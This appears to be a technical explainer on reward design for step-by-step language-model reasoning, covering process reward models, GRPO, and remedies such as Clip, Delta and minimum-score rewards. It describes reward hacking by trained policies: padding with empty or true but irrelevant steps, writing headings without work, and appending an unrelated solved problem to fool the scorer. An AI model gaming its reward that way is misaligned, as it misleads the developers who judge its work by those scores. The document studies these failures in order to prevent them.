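# Reward design for step-by-step reasoning: correctness, relevance and progress toward the goal

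## What a reward can ask of a reasoning step

A language model that works on a mathematics problem usually writes out a solution in steps before it gives an answer. A step might be a line of algebra, a deduction, or a command in a formal proof. Developers improve this kind of reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Reward design is the choice of scoring procedure. The simplest choice is to score only the final answer. A developer can also score each step, but then has to decide what makes a step good. Checking that each step is true is not enough, because many true steps do not help answer the question.

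What counts as one step is partly a convention. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers judge written reasoning, reports that most methods split the text at sentences or blank lines, so the size of a step depends on how the model learned to format text in earlier training. Any reward given per step is therefore partly arbitrary too.

### How scores become training

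In reinforcement learning the model is the policy, a rule for choosing what to write next given the problem and the text so far. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, spell this out at the level of tokens (words or pieces of words). The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything the model has written, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the return is the sum of all rewards that one response collects. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

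$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the maximum length of the response. Because the return is a plain sum, one reward of 1 at the end gives the same return as ten rewards of 0.1 along the way.

Many of the experiments in this field use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares the policy's attempts with each other. For one problem the policy writes a group of $G$ solutions, and each solution $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula for the advantage, the number that decides whether training encourages or discourages a solution:

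$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions, two of them right, and each right solution gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two right solutions and lowers it for the other six. A cap limits how far one update can move the policy, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't favor any solution over another.

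*VeriGate* (2026) starts from the limitation that every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If a correct solution includes three lines that contribute nothing, training encourages them along with the rest. It also discourages nine sound steps when they appear in a wrong solution with a single mistake.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

An outcome reward is given once, for a correct final answer or a complete valid proof. It needs a verifier, a program or model that checks the answer or proof. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a simple verifier for mathematics. The model must put its answer in a box, and a rule compares the contents with the known answer. A second, smaller rule rewards the right format. Training on checks like this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert (2026),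 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts it among the three main methods of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text.

Process rewards apply to individual steps, and GRPO can use them too. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version that normalizes the step rewards and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized rewards from the steps that follow. This assigns credit more precisely than a single reward for the whole solution, provided that the step rewards measure what the developer thinks they measure.

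No rule can check a step in most ordinary-language reasoning, so developers train a process reward model (PRM), usually a language model adapted to score each step. An outcome reward model scores whole solutions. Developers can also use either model without reinforcement learning, to pick the best of many finished solutions.

Learned scores bring the risk of reward hacking, where a policy raises the measured reward without doing the task better. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as the reason for keeping neural reward models, both outcome and process, out of its reasoning training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), finds that process reward models (PRMs) often beat outcome models at selecting among finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes win. Over thousands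 of training updates, a policy can shift toward whatever the PRM overrates, whereas selection leaves the solutions unchanged.

### Truth, relevance, novelty and progress

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the current criteria for reasoning steps into groundedness (the step agrees with the given information), validity (it contains no errors), coherence (earlier steps supply what it needs) and utility (it contributes to a correct answer). They also discuss two common faults, redundancy and irrelevance. For reward design, it helps to regroup these criteria and faults into four questions: is the step true or validly derived, is it relevant to the question, does it add anything to the earlier steps, and does it bring the answer closer?

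*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its labelling screen with an easy problem that also shows how the answers differ. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? Suppose a model has written $x$ for the numerator and $3x - 7$ for the denominator, and continues: "2/5 is less than one half, so the numerator is less than half the denominator." This line is true, it concerns the fraction in the question, and no earlier line stated it. But it makes no progress, because the next step is still to write $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$ and solve for $x$, which gives 14. A correctness reward, which depends only on truth or valid derivation, gives the line full credit.

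Other steps are true but don't help answer the question. Stating "The denominator is $3x - 7$" a second time is relevant but adds nothing, while a step such as "7 is a prime number" may be new and still have no bearing on the question.

A step can also be wrong but useful. Models often reach right answers through wrong steps, especially on harder problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a figure of 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. An outcome reward gives credit to all of those solutions.

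Some of the four questions are also much harder to mark than others. *PRO-Step* (2026) trained a PRM for models that search documents while they reason, using labels from QwQ-32B. When a frontier model audited those labels, the two models agreed closely on steps that gave an answer (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and moderately on search steps (0.52). On intermediate reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a passage gave "new useful information", kappa was 0.12, which is close to chance. Such steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

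### Where the labels come from

A PRM learns from solutions whose steps have already been labeled, most directly by people. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a typical procedure, using a definition of error from Uesato and colleagues (2022). An annotator looks for the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that makes the correct solution unreachable unless the step is revised. The annotator then labels every step before that point correct and every step after it incorrect. A step that contributes nothing therefore gets the same label as the key insight if both come before the first error.

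Human marks are expensive, and in 2023 Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with automatic continuation. Take a solution and cut it off after step $i$. Have a model finish it from there $N$ times, and compare the resulting answers $a_1, \ldots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. The soft label of the step is the share of continuations that succeed:

$$y_i = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}$$

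The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter model to write the continuations, with $N = 8$, and trained their process reward model on hard labels for convenience. Rewards from this model raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 28.6% to 33.0%. Rewards from an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%.

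This procedure estimates future success. Shao and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and they trained their PRM to predict two labels that stood for "has potential" and "no potential". But in the same paper they wrote that a step with more successful continuations gets a higher "correctness score", and people now use that less precise term for PRM outputs in general.

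A false step gets a hard label of 1 if the continuing model recovers from it even once in eight tries, and a true step in a very hard problem gets 0 if that model is too weak to finish. The remark that the numerator is less than half the denominator changes nothing, but if six of eight continuations succeeded before it, about six of eight should succeed after it, so it gets a soft label near 0.75 and a hard label of 1. The label describes the position the solution has reached. Isolating the step's contribution requires subtracting the success rate before it, which is the idea behind progress rewards.

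Surveys now make this distinction explicitly. Liu and colleagues separate value-based labels, which estimate the chance of a correct final answer, from correctness-based ones, and point out that a logically correct step need not be the one more likely to lead to a correct answer. Pan and colleagues report evidence that the two may be independent dimensions, since a reward model with separate outputs for correctness and future success did better than one trained on future success alone. They also list practical weaknesses of labels estimated from sampled continuations, including the amount of sampling required, lower accuracy for early steps, and continuations that reach the right answer by an invalid route.

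*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the technique to models that write software tests. It judges a step by the success rate of continuations from that step relative to the rate from the text before it, which is closer to measuring progress. For first steps and steps that follow text with no successful continuations, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.5. People checked 450 of the step labels and changed 46.

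A newer source of labels is a formal proof checker. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of an ordinary-language proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and marks the step according to whether the translation passes. A correct step can still fail this check. In one example, LeanPRM marked a sound step as an error because the Lean translation named a library theorem in a form that the installed version did not accept. LeanPRM also marks the first unjustified step as an error even if it is true, while ProcessBench, a standard test for PRMs, counts a missing justification as an error only if it damages the solution.

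### The neutral mark of 2023

The best-known set of human step labels has a separate label for correct steps that make no progress. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, using models built on GPT-4, collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. Labellers could mark each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify; a positive step also made progress towards the solution; and any other step was negative.

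The written instructions used the names Great, Okay and Bad, and they were more specific. Okay was for steps that repeat a known fact, restate the problem, offer encouragement or stall. In one example, the problem is to find the last digit of $2^{10000}$. If a model starts listing the powers of two with their last digits, the first lines should be labelled Great because they build towards the pattern. If it keeps listing, the labeller should switch to Okay somewhere between $2^6$ and $2^{10}$, because the later lines, though still correct, only repeat a pattern that the earlier ones already show.

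These marks did not correspond exactly to the four questions. Off-topic text was marked Bad, so irrelevant and false steps got the same label. A sensible attempt could be marked Great even if it later proved to be the wrong direction, so a positive mark did not guarantee progress. The paper's main text describes neutral as a mark for ambiguous cases, which is rather different from the definition in its appendix.

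In the first phase of the project, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers rated several alternative next steps at each point of a solution. The solution then continued from a random positive step, or from a neutral one if no step was positive. The researchers report that this often led to long runs of neutral steps, each sensible enough on its own, that made "frustratingly slow progress" towards an answer. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step.

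Lightman and colleagues dropped the separate neutral category when they combined step scores into a single score for ranking solutions. They tried counting neutral steps as positive and as negative. When they multiplied the step scores together, the PRM's top choice among 1,860 solutions per problem was right 78.2% of the time with neutral steps counted as positive and 77.4% with them counted as negative. When they used the lowest step score instead, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%. The larger gap amounts to four problems on the 500-problem test set. They chose to count neutral steps as positive. Later that year, Shao and colleagues also found little difference between using two classes and three, and used two.

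This decision was reasonable because the PRM was only choosing among finished solutions. The researchers deliberately left reinforcement learning out of the study, so the model that wrote the solutions was not being trained against the PRM. The frequency of neutral steps was fixed before the PRM saw the solutions, and the researchers note that multiplying probabilities slightly penalizes long solutions anyway. In reinforcement learning, however, the return is a sum of rewards, so if every correct step earns a positive reward, each extra neutral step increases the return.

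## Why true conclusions can be produced without end

Even if a checker accepted every valid step and rejected every invalid one, the policy would never run out of neutral steps to add.

Any statement P implies "P or Q", whatever Q is. If the numerator of a fraction is 14, then it is true that the numerator is 14 or Paris is in Peru, and this stays true with any other sentence in place of the one about Paris. It also follows that the numerator plus 1 is 15, that the numerator plus 2 is 16, and so on. Restating the numerator is also valid every time. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, give restatement as their reason for rewarding new deductions instead of merely valid ones. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, write reasoning problems as logic programs, which are lists of facts and rules, and note that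 a program that implies infinitely many facts also has infinitely many valid proof steps.

Formal proofs have the same gap. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models using Lean to check each tactic, a command that forms one step of a proof. A tactic counts as verified if Lean reports no error in it, "even if it does not contribute to closing the proof". One of their trained models attempted a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for every function $f$ on the integers with $f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a+b))$ for all $a$ and $b$. The model substituted nine pairs of numbers, from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and simplified the results. It then called a tactic for linear integer arithmetic, which failed because it cannot handle an unknown function. Lean had accepted all nine substitutions, and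 there are infinitely many more pairs to try.

### Twelve people and one question

A small example shows how this affects the reward. The task is to decide whether A is taller than D, given that A is taller than B, B is taller than C, and C is taller than D. The problem also includes seven comparisons among eight other people, E to L: E is taller than F, F is taller than G, and so on down to L.

The proof takes two steps. A is taller than B and B is taller than C, so A is taller than C. C is taller than D, so A is taller than D.

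The other eight people form 28 pairs. The problem states 7 of those comparisons, which leaves 21 for the policy to derive, starting with "E is taller than G". Each follows in one step from two comparisons that the policy already has. All 21 are off-target conclusions, which are true but don't help reach the goal. With $n$ other people instead of eight, there are $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ such conclusions. With 100, there are 4,851, although the proof still takes two steps.

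If each true step earns 1 point and the right answer earns 5, the proof scores 2 + 5 = 7. The proof plus all 21 detours scores 23 + 5 = 28. The detours alone, with no answer, score 21, three times as much as the proof.

If these three traces (complete pieces of written reasoning) formed a GRPO group, the mean reward would be 18.7 and the standard deviation 8.7. The clean proof would get an advantage of −1.34, the padded proof +1.07 and the detours alone +0.27. Training would make the clean proof less probable and the other two traces more probable, even though the detours alone never mention A or D. Some real policies have learned to pad in a similar way.

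### Averages and minimums

The obvious fix is to use the average or the lowest of the step scores instead of their sum, and then add the 5 points for the answer.

| Trace | True steps | Right answer | Sum + answer | Average + answer | Minimum + answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof | 2 | yes | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| The proof plus 21 detours | 23 | yes | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| The 21 detours alone | 21 | no | 21 | 1 | 1 |

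Padding now leaves the reward unchanged, so the clean proof and the padded one tie. Every step in the table is true, so the average and the minimum are both 1 in every row, and only the 5 points for the answer separate the detours from the proof. Without that outcome reward, all three traces would tie, because neither the average nor the minimum distinguishes useful steps from useless ones.

Adding true steps to a trace also dilutes the effect of any mistake on the average. Two true steps and one false one average 0.67, but adding the 21 true detours raises the average to 0.96. *Core* (2024) describes the same trick in long factual answers, where a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden can get a perfect score for factual precision by repeating "Biden is a human." ten times. *P2S* (2026) gives later steps more weight when it averages its step rewards, to leave room for early exploration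 and missteps. If those rewards measured only truth, this weighting would make the dilution worse, because it would take fewer true detours after an early mistake to outweigh it.

Using the minimum step score avoids this problem, because true steps can't offset a false one. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built a training method on the minimum in *Stop Summation*. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. They point out that the range of a sum grows with the number of steps, while the minimum stays within the range of a single score. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math models, training on the sum collapsed at update 25, whereas training on the minimum was still stable after 200 updates. However, their scorer was a learned PRM, which can score steps wrongly, so the collapse is not clear evidence about the effect of true but irrelevant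 steps.

Adding a step can never raise the minimum step score, and if the scorer is noisy, every extra step risks lowering it. This discourages padding, but also careful intermediate work.

### When padding pays

Suppose the policy adds $k$ detours to a trace, each earning a reward of $c$. Let $R$ be the outcome reward, $p$ the chance of a right answer without the detours and $p'$ the chance with them. If the rewards simply add up, padding pays when

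$$kc > (p - p')R$$

The added step reward must exceed the expected loss of outcome reward. If the detours replace useful steps instead of being added to them, the reward those useful steps would have earned also counts as a loss.

In the height example, adding detours leaves the proof intact, so $p - p'$ is zero and padding raises the total reward for any positive $c$. Replacing the proof with 21 detours loses the reward for two steps and the answer, so it raises the total only if $19c > 5$, or $c$ is above about 0.26. With $c = 0.2$, the proof scores 5.4, the padded proof 9.6 and the detours alone 4.2. Lowering $c$ below about 0.26 therefore removes the incentive to skip the proof, but the incentive to pad it remains until $c$ reaches zero.

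GRPO makes shrinking $c$ even less effective. When the attempts in a group are all right or all wrong, they get the same outcome reward and differ only in their number of true steps. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels $c$ (apart from a tiny constant that some implementations add to the divisor). A step reward of 0.01 therefore produces the same advantages as a step reward of 1, and the attempt with the most true steps gets the highest advantage.

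Setting $c$ to zero leaves a pure outcome reward, which Opedal and colleagues call the "correctness" reward. The model receives it only for a complete, valid proof of the goal, so detours are neither rewarded nor penalized. In Opedal and colleagues' experiments with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, this reward generally produced less efficient proofs than rewards that also accounted for length or search effort.

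True but irrelevant steps can also lead to a wrong answer. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) gives an example with made-up categories, in which InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had to decide whether Alex is hot. The model correctly derived that Alex is a dumpus, and the problem stated that no dumpus is hot. Instead of using that rule, the model derived that Alex is a vumpus and then a numpus, which were true but irrelevant. It then invented a rule about numpuses and reached the wrong answer.

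Harm of this kind discourages padding, but not always enough to prevent it. Take $c = 1$ and $R = 5$, and suppose the policy would otherwise always succeed and each detour cuts its chance of success by a quarter. One detour gains 1 point but loses 1.25 on average, so it lowers the expected total reward. Three detours gain 3 and lose only 2.89, which raises it. Each further detour loses less than the one before because less expected outcome reward remains.

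For the same reason, the incentive to pad should be strongest on problems the policy rarely solves, where $p$ is small. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, saw a similar effect with a reward based on length instead of truth. Their reward penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. With enough training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself, and they found that the pressure to do so was stronger when training accuracy was low. They reduced the problem by penalizing repeated phrases, but that penalty would not apply to 21 different comparisons.

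### Limits, discounts and charges

A length limit caps the gain from padding, but padding up to the limit still raises the reward. If the height problem allows ten steps, the highest-scoring trace is the two-step proof plus eight detours, which earns 15 points. The limit discourages padding only when the padding leaves no room for the answer. Yeo and colleagues observed this even with a plain reward of 1 for each right answer. Their models' reasoning grew until it hit the limit of 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell as more solutions ran over, and the share running over then levelled off. They conclude that the limit acts as an implicit penalty on length. A time limit on the checker can have a similar effect. Kim and Yun treated any proof that took Lean more than 15 seconds to check as a failure, and found that limits of 10 to 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30. They attribute this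 to a bias towards shorter proofs.

Discounting shrinks later rewards by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), standard pipelines for training on human feedback have not used it, although reasoning may require it. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the case where only a correct final answer earns reward. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful solutions. A small penalty per step has the same effect. Too strong a discount favours speed over accuracy. If $\gamma$ is below 0.9, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time has a higher expected reward than one that always succeeds but takes one step longer.

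Positive step rewards spoil this result. Suppose a trace has a discounted return of $G$, and the policy inserts a detour at the start. The detour earns $c$ and delays everything else by one step, so the new return is $c + \gamma G$, and padding pays when

$$c > (1-\gamma)G$$

The height proof reaches its answer at the second step, so $G = 1 + 6\gamma$, and padding raises the score for any $\gamma$ above 5/6. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the proof scores 6.4 alone and 9.6 when preceded by 21 detours. Lowering $\gamma$ to 5/6 would remove the gain, but it would also cut the value of an answer ten steps away to about 16%, a serious drawback on problems that need long solutions. When Yeo and colleagues lowered the discount factor on the reward for right answers, their model abandoned approaches too quickly and its accuracy fell.

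A fixed penalty per step works more directly. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) observes that step rewards which are never negative cannot penalize ineffective steps. If every step in the height example loses 1.2 points, a true step nets −0.2, and the scores are finally in the right order, with 4.6 for the proof, 0.4 for the padded proof and −4.2 for the detours alone. But the penalty also applies to necessary steps. A successful proof of more than 25 steps would score below zero, so the policy would score higher by writing nothing.

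Sometimes the scale of the reward penalizes extra steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the reward for a step to $\log q$, where $q$ is the PRM's estimate of the probability that the step is correct. A step the PRM is certain is correct then gets a reward of 0, and any other step gets a negative reward. Twenty-one detours with $q = 0.99$ would lower the total reward by about 0.2, whereas using $q$ as the reward, with the same PRM and the same estimates, would raise it by 20.8.

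Kim and Yun also do not reward a tactic merely for being correct. In a failed proof, each sound tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the tactics from the error onwards score −0.1. In a successful proof, every tactic scores 1, including any that did nothing. But each score affects only the first token of its own tactic, and the method does not add in the scores of later tactics. Average proof length stayed stable during training. On the formal competition problems in MiniF2F, the share solved within 64 attempts was 59.2% with this method and 57.5% when later rewards were added in.

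### Off-target truths and undetected errors

A policy can also earn step rewards by fooling the PRM. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a PRM rewards plausible-looking steps instead of valid ones, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Cheng and colleagues found an extreme case. Even when they used the minimum step reward instead of the sum, policies trained only on the PRM eventually learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to return an empty response, all of which the PRM scored highly. The researchers attribute this to the PRM scoring each step without access to later ones, which means it cannot detect that no solution follows.

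A better checker would catch these undetected errors, but it would still accept "E is taller than G", which is true. It may even increase the reward for padding. A checker that wrongly rejects one true step in ten would give the 21 detours 18.9 points on average, while a perfect checker would give them 21.

A developer can find out which problem a training run has by rechecking a sample of the high-scoring steps, either by hand or with a stronger verifier. If many are false or empty, the checker needs to be improved. If they are correct and substantive but the policy still isn't answering the question, the developer has to change what the reward measures.

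## What models learned when each correct step was rewarded

The height example gave 1 point for each true step and 5 for the right answer. Gao, Xu and colleagues used almost the same rewards in an experiment from October 2024, reported in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They gave a policy 5 points for a right answer and added a PRM's score, between 0 and 1, for every step.

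### Points for every step

The policy was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained it with PPO, tested it on the MATH benchmark, and built the PRM from the same model. They labeled the PRM's training data with the hard labels introduced in *Math-Shepherd*. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model wrote eight continuations from each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer.

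The table gives accuracy on MATH when the model always writes its most probable next token (greedy decoding).

| Reward during training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.90 |
| Right answer only | 30.58 |
| Right answer + learned outcome score | 30.57 |
| Right answer + raw step scores | 11.16 after epoch 1 |
| Right answer + normalized step scores | 29.66 after epoch 2, 12.36 after epoch 5 |
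| Right answer + Clip | 30.30 |
| Right answer + Delta | 30.68 |
| Right answer + Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

Rewarding the model with raw step scores cut its accuracy to less than half of what it was before training. The researchers report the figure for the first epoch because performance degraded badly in later ones. Normalizing the scores delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

In one example, the policy was asked for the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It wrote the headings "Understand pattern" (score 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97), "Establish formula" (0.96), "Plug numbers into formula" (0.94) and "Solve" (0.93), with no work under any of them. Later steps were just an emoji (0.20), "Step ready" (0.12) and "Step nothing" (0.13). The return was 146.42, about 29 times the reward for a right answer. Since no step can score above 1, the response must have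 had more than 140 steps.

These are two different faults. The headings contain nothing false and concern the question, so even a perfect correctness checker might pass them. "Step nothing" is neither true nor false, and the PRM's low score for it was about right. But that score was still positive, so thirty-nine copies of "Step nothing" earn slightly more than a right answer.

The labels made this worse because they counted an empty step after sound work as correct, since continuations from it still succeeded. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding correctness, because the policy earned reward both for steps that were true but useless and for steps that were empty.

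Gao and colleagues tested the effect of repetition separately by padding finished solutions and comparing their returns with those of the originals. In one example, a word problem about sharing 220 baseball cards among brothers, they added empty steps such as "Step done." at the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the last line, "The answer is: 110". With raw step scores, the solutions with empty steps or a repeated middle step had far higher returns than the original.

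### Clip and Delta

The researchers proposed two repairs, which can work separately or together. Write $q_k$ for the PRM's score for step $k$. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from every score and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k = \min(q_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, the reward for "Solve" would fall from 0.93 to 0, and the reward for "Step nothing" would fall from 0.13 to -0.77. No step could then increase the return, but a correct step that doesn't advance the solution would not be penalized if it scored above the threshold.

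Delta subtracts the next step's score. In a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r_k = \begin{cases} q_k - q_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ q_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no process reward because the outcome reward already covers it. When the rewards from step $k$ onward are added up, the scores in between cancel:

$$(q_k - q_{k+1}) + (q_{k+1} - q_{k+2}) + \dots + (q_{K-2} - q_{K-1}) + q_{K-1} = q_k$$

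Excluding the outcome reward, the return from step $k$ onward equals the score of step $k$. A hundred extra steps at the end therefore add nothing to the credit of earlier steps. The process rewards for the whole solution sum to the first step's score, which is at most 1.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one, which bounds the total reward but doesn't measure progress. Suppose the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Delta gives them rewards of −0.2, −0.2 and 0.9, so the returns from each step onward equal the original scores. A progress reward would subtract the previous score instead, giving the second and third steps 0.2 each. Under Delta, a correct but unnecessary step that scores 0.9 gets as much credit as a decisive step with the same score.

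When Clip is applied before Delta, the return from each step onward equals that step's clipped score, which is zero for steps above the threshold and negative for steps below it. Empty steps are now penalized, but off-target conclusions get zero, the same as steps the solution needs.

This combination had the best greedy accuracy in the table, 0.86 points above training on right answers alone. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. With greedy decoding, four of them gained 0.2 to 0.7 points on MATH, and Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct lost 0.4. When the models sampled their answers, all six gained 0.4 to 1.8 points. The repairs mostly kept the PRM from doing harm.

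### Charging for length, and averaging

Gao and colleagues also tried two familiar remedies on their padded solutions. One was a length penalty, subtracted from each step's score. (They describe the penalty as constant, but their formula multiplies it by the step's position.) Solutions with empty steps or a repeated middle step still had much higher returns than the originals, because an added step raises the return whenever its score exceeds the penalty. Even if the penalty grew by 0.01 with each position, repeating a step that scores 0.95 would keep raising the return until about the 95th step.

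The other remedy, length normalization, divides each step's score by the number of steps, so the return is an average. It failed when models repeated the last line often enough. If the first four steps each score 0.8 and the final answer line scores 0.98, the average is 0.84. Twenty more copies of the answer line raise it to 0.95.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding the average correctness of steps can also fail during training. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-7B using a 14-billion-parameter PRM that wrote out its reasons before judging each step. One of their rewards gave 60% of the weight to the PRM's final verdict on the solution and 40% to the share of steps that the PRM marked correct. With this reward, both the reward and the number of steps rose steadily, but accuracy was the lowest among the four ways of using the PRM that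 they compared.

Their example asks for the sum of all bases $b$ above 9 in which $17_b$ divides $97_b$. The policy solved it in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270, with new lines including "Similarly, $97_b$ is another number in base $b$." Both solutions reach the right answer, 70. Nearly everything in the longer one is true, though one line lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, and the solution later discards it. If the PRM marks that line wrong, the solution loses 1/39 of the step component, whereas a 19-step solution would lose 1/19. Adding true steps therefore dilutes the penalty for a wrong one, and a better checker would not remove the incentive to add them.

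Another reward in the same study had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step $1/K$ in a solution of $K$ steps, then compared that value with the step rewards from all the other attempts. A correct step in a ten-step solution gets 0.1, which is low compared with the 1 given to the only step in a one-step solution. The policy therefore learned to put its entire solution in one step. The problem is that the reward depends on the number of steps, which the policy controls by choosing where one step ends and the next begins.

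Rahman and colleagues found an even clearer case of true but irrelevant text when they rewarded only the PRM's final verdict and left the format free. One policy, asked how many minutes a walk takes, answered 2.5 instead of 204, then added a different problem, multiplying a matrix by −1/2, and solved that correctly. The PRM gave the response a full reward of 1. The added solution was correct but irrelevant, and it caused the PRM to misjudge the answer to the walking problem. Policies trained with two of the reward models earned perfect training rewards this way within 50 to 100 updates, while their accuracy on the benchmarks fell almost to zero. Requiring a single answer with nothing after it prevented this. Training on the verdict alone then gave an average accuracy of 41.1% across three benchmarks, compared with 38% for training on known answers.

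Models have also increased their reward by repeating themselves outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to judge answers by writing critiques. A process reward measured how similar these were to human critiques. When that reward was based on recall, meaning how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. The researchers switched to F1, which also penalizes unmatched critiques. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and the process reward rose as the outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

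### Taking the minimum

Cheng and colleagues gave the clearest account of why summing step scores goes wrong. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the lowest score. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they trained their PRM on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. The PRM gave negative scores to steps it classified as wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model was one of the best open PRMs of early 2025 at finding the first error in a solution.

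One nine-step attempt shows the effect of summing step scores. The first three steps planned the solution, and the other six carried it out, with mistakes. Each step's return was its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The process reward model (PRM) scored the planning highly, so the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution steps had negative returns, between −0.17 and −1.24. An update on these returns makes planning more probable and solving less probable.

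Policies did learn to describe a solution without carrying it out. When asked to compute a sum of three terms such as $1/\cos^2 10°$, one policy wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to apply. The last step was to add the results and obtain the final value, but the policy never calculated one. This is very similar to "Plug numbers into formula" in the 2024 experiment, although the PRM, labels and training algorithm were all different. The advice wasn't false, so this failure is more like the true but useless steps than the checker errors.

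To use the minimum without rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues reweighted the scores before adding them up:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

Lower scores get larger weights, and the smaller the temperature $T$, the more the lowest score dominates. If three steps have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, then at $T = 0.1$, the setting they used, the third step keeps almost all of its −0.5 and the other two scores shrink to almost zero. All three steps then have a return of about −0.5. In the nine-step attempt, this approach made every return negative, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

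The table shows accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks, for three Qwen policies trained on about 8,000 MATH problems. In the last column, the policies also received outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems.

| Policy | Before training | Outcome reward only | PRM only, minimum | PRM, minimum + some outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
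| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

When step scores were summed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance had dropped to about 30 by update 80, well below where it started. Using the minimum step score also made training faster. Runs that used the process reward model this way needed about 30% as many updates as runs with the outcome reward to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

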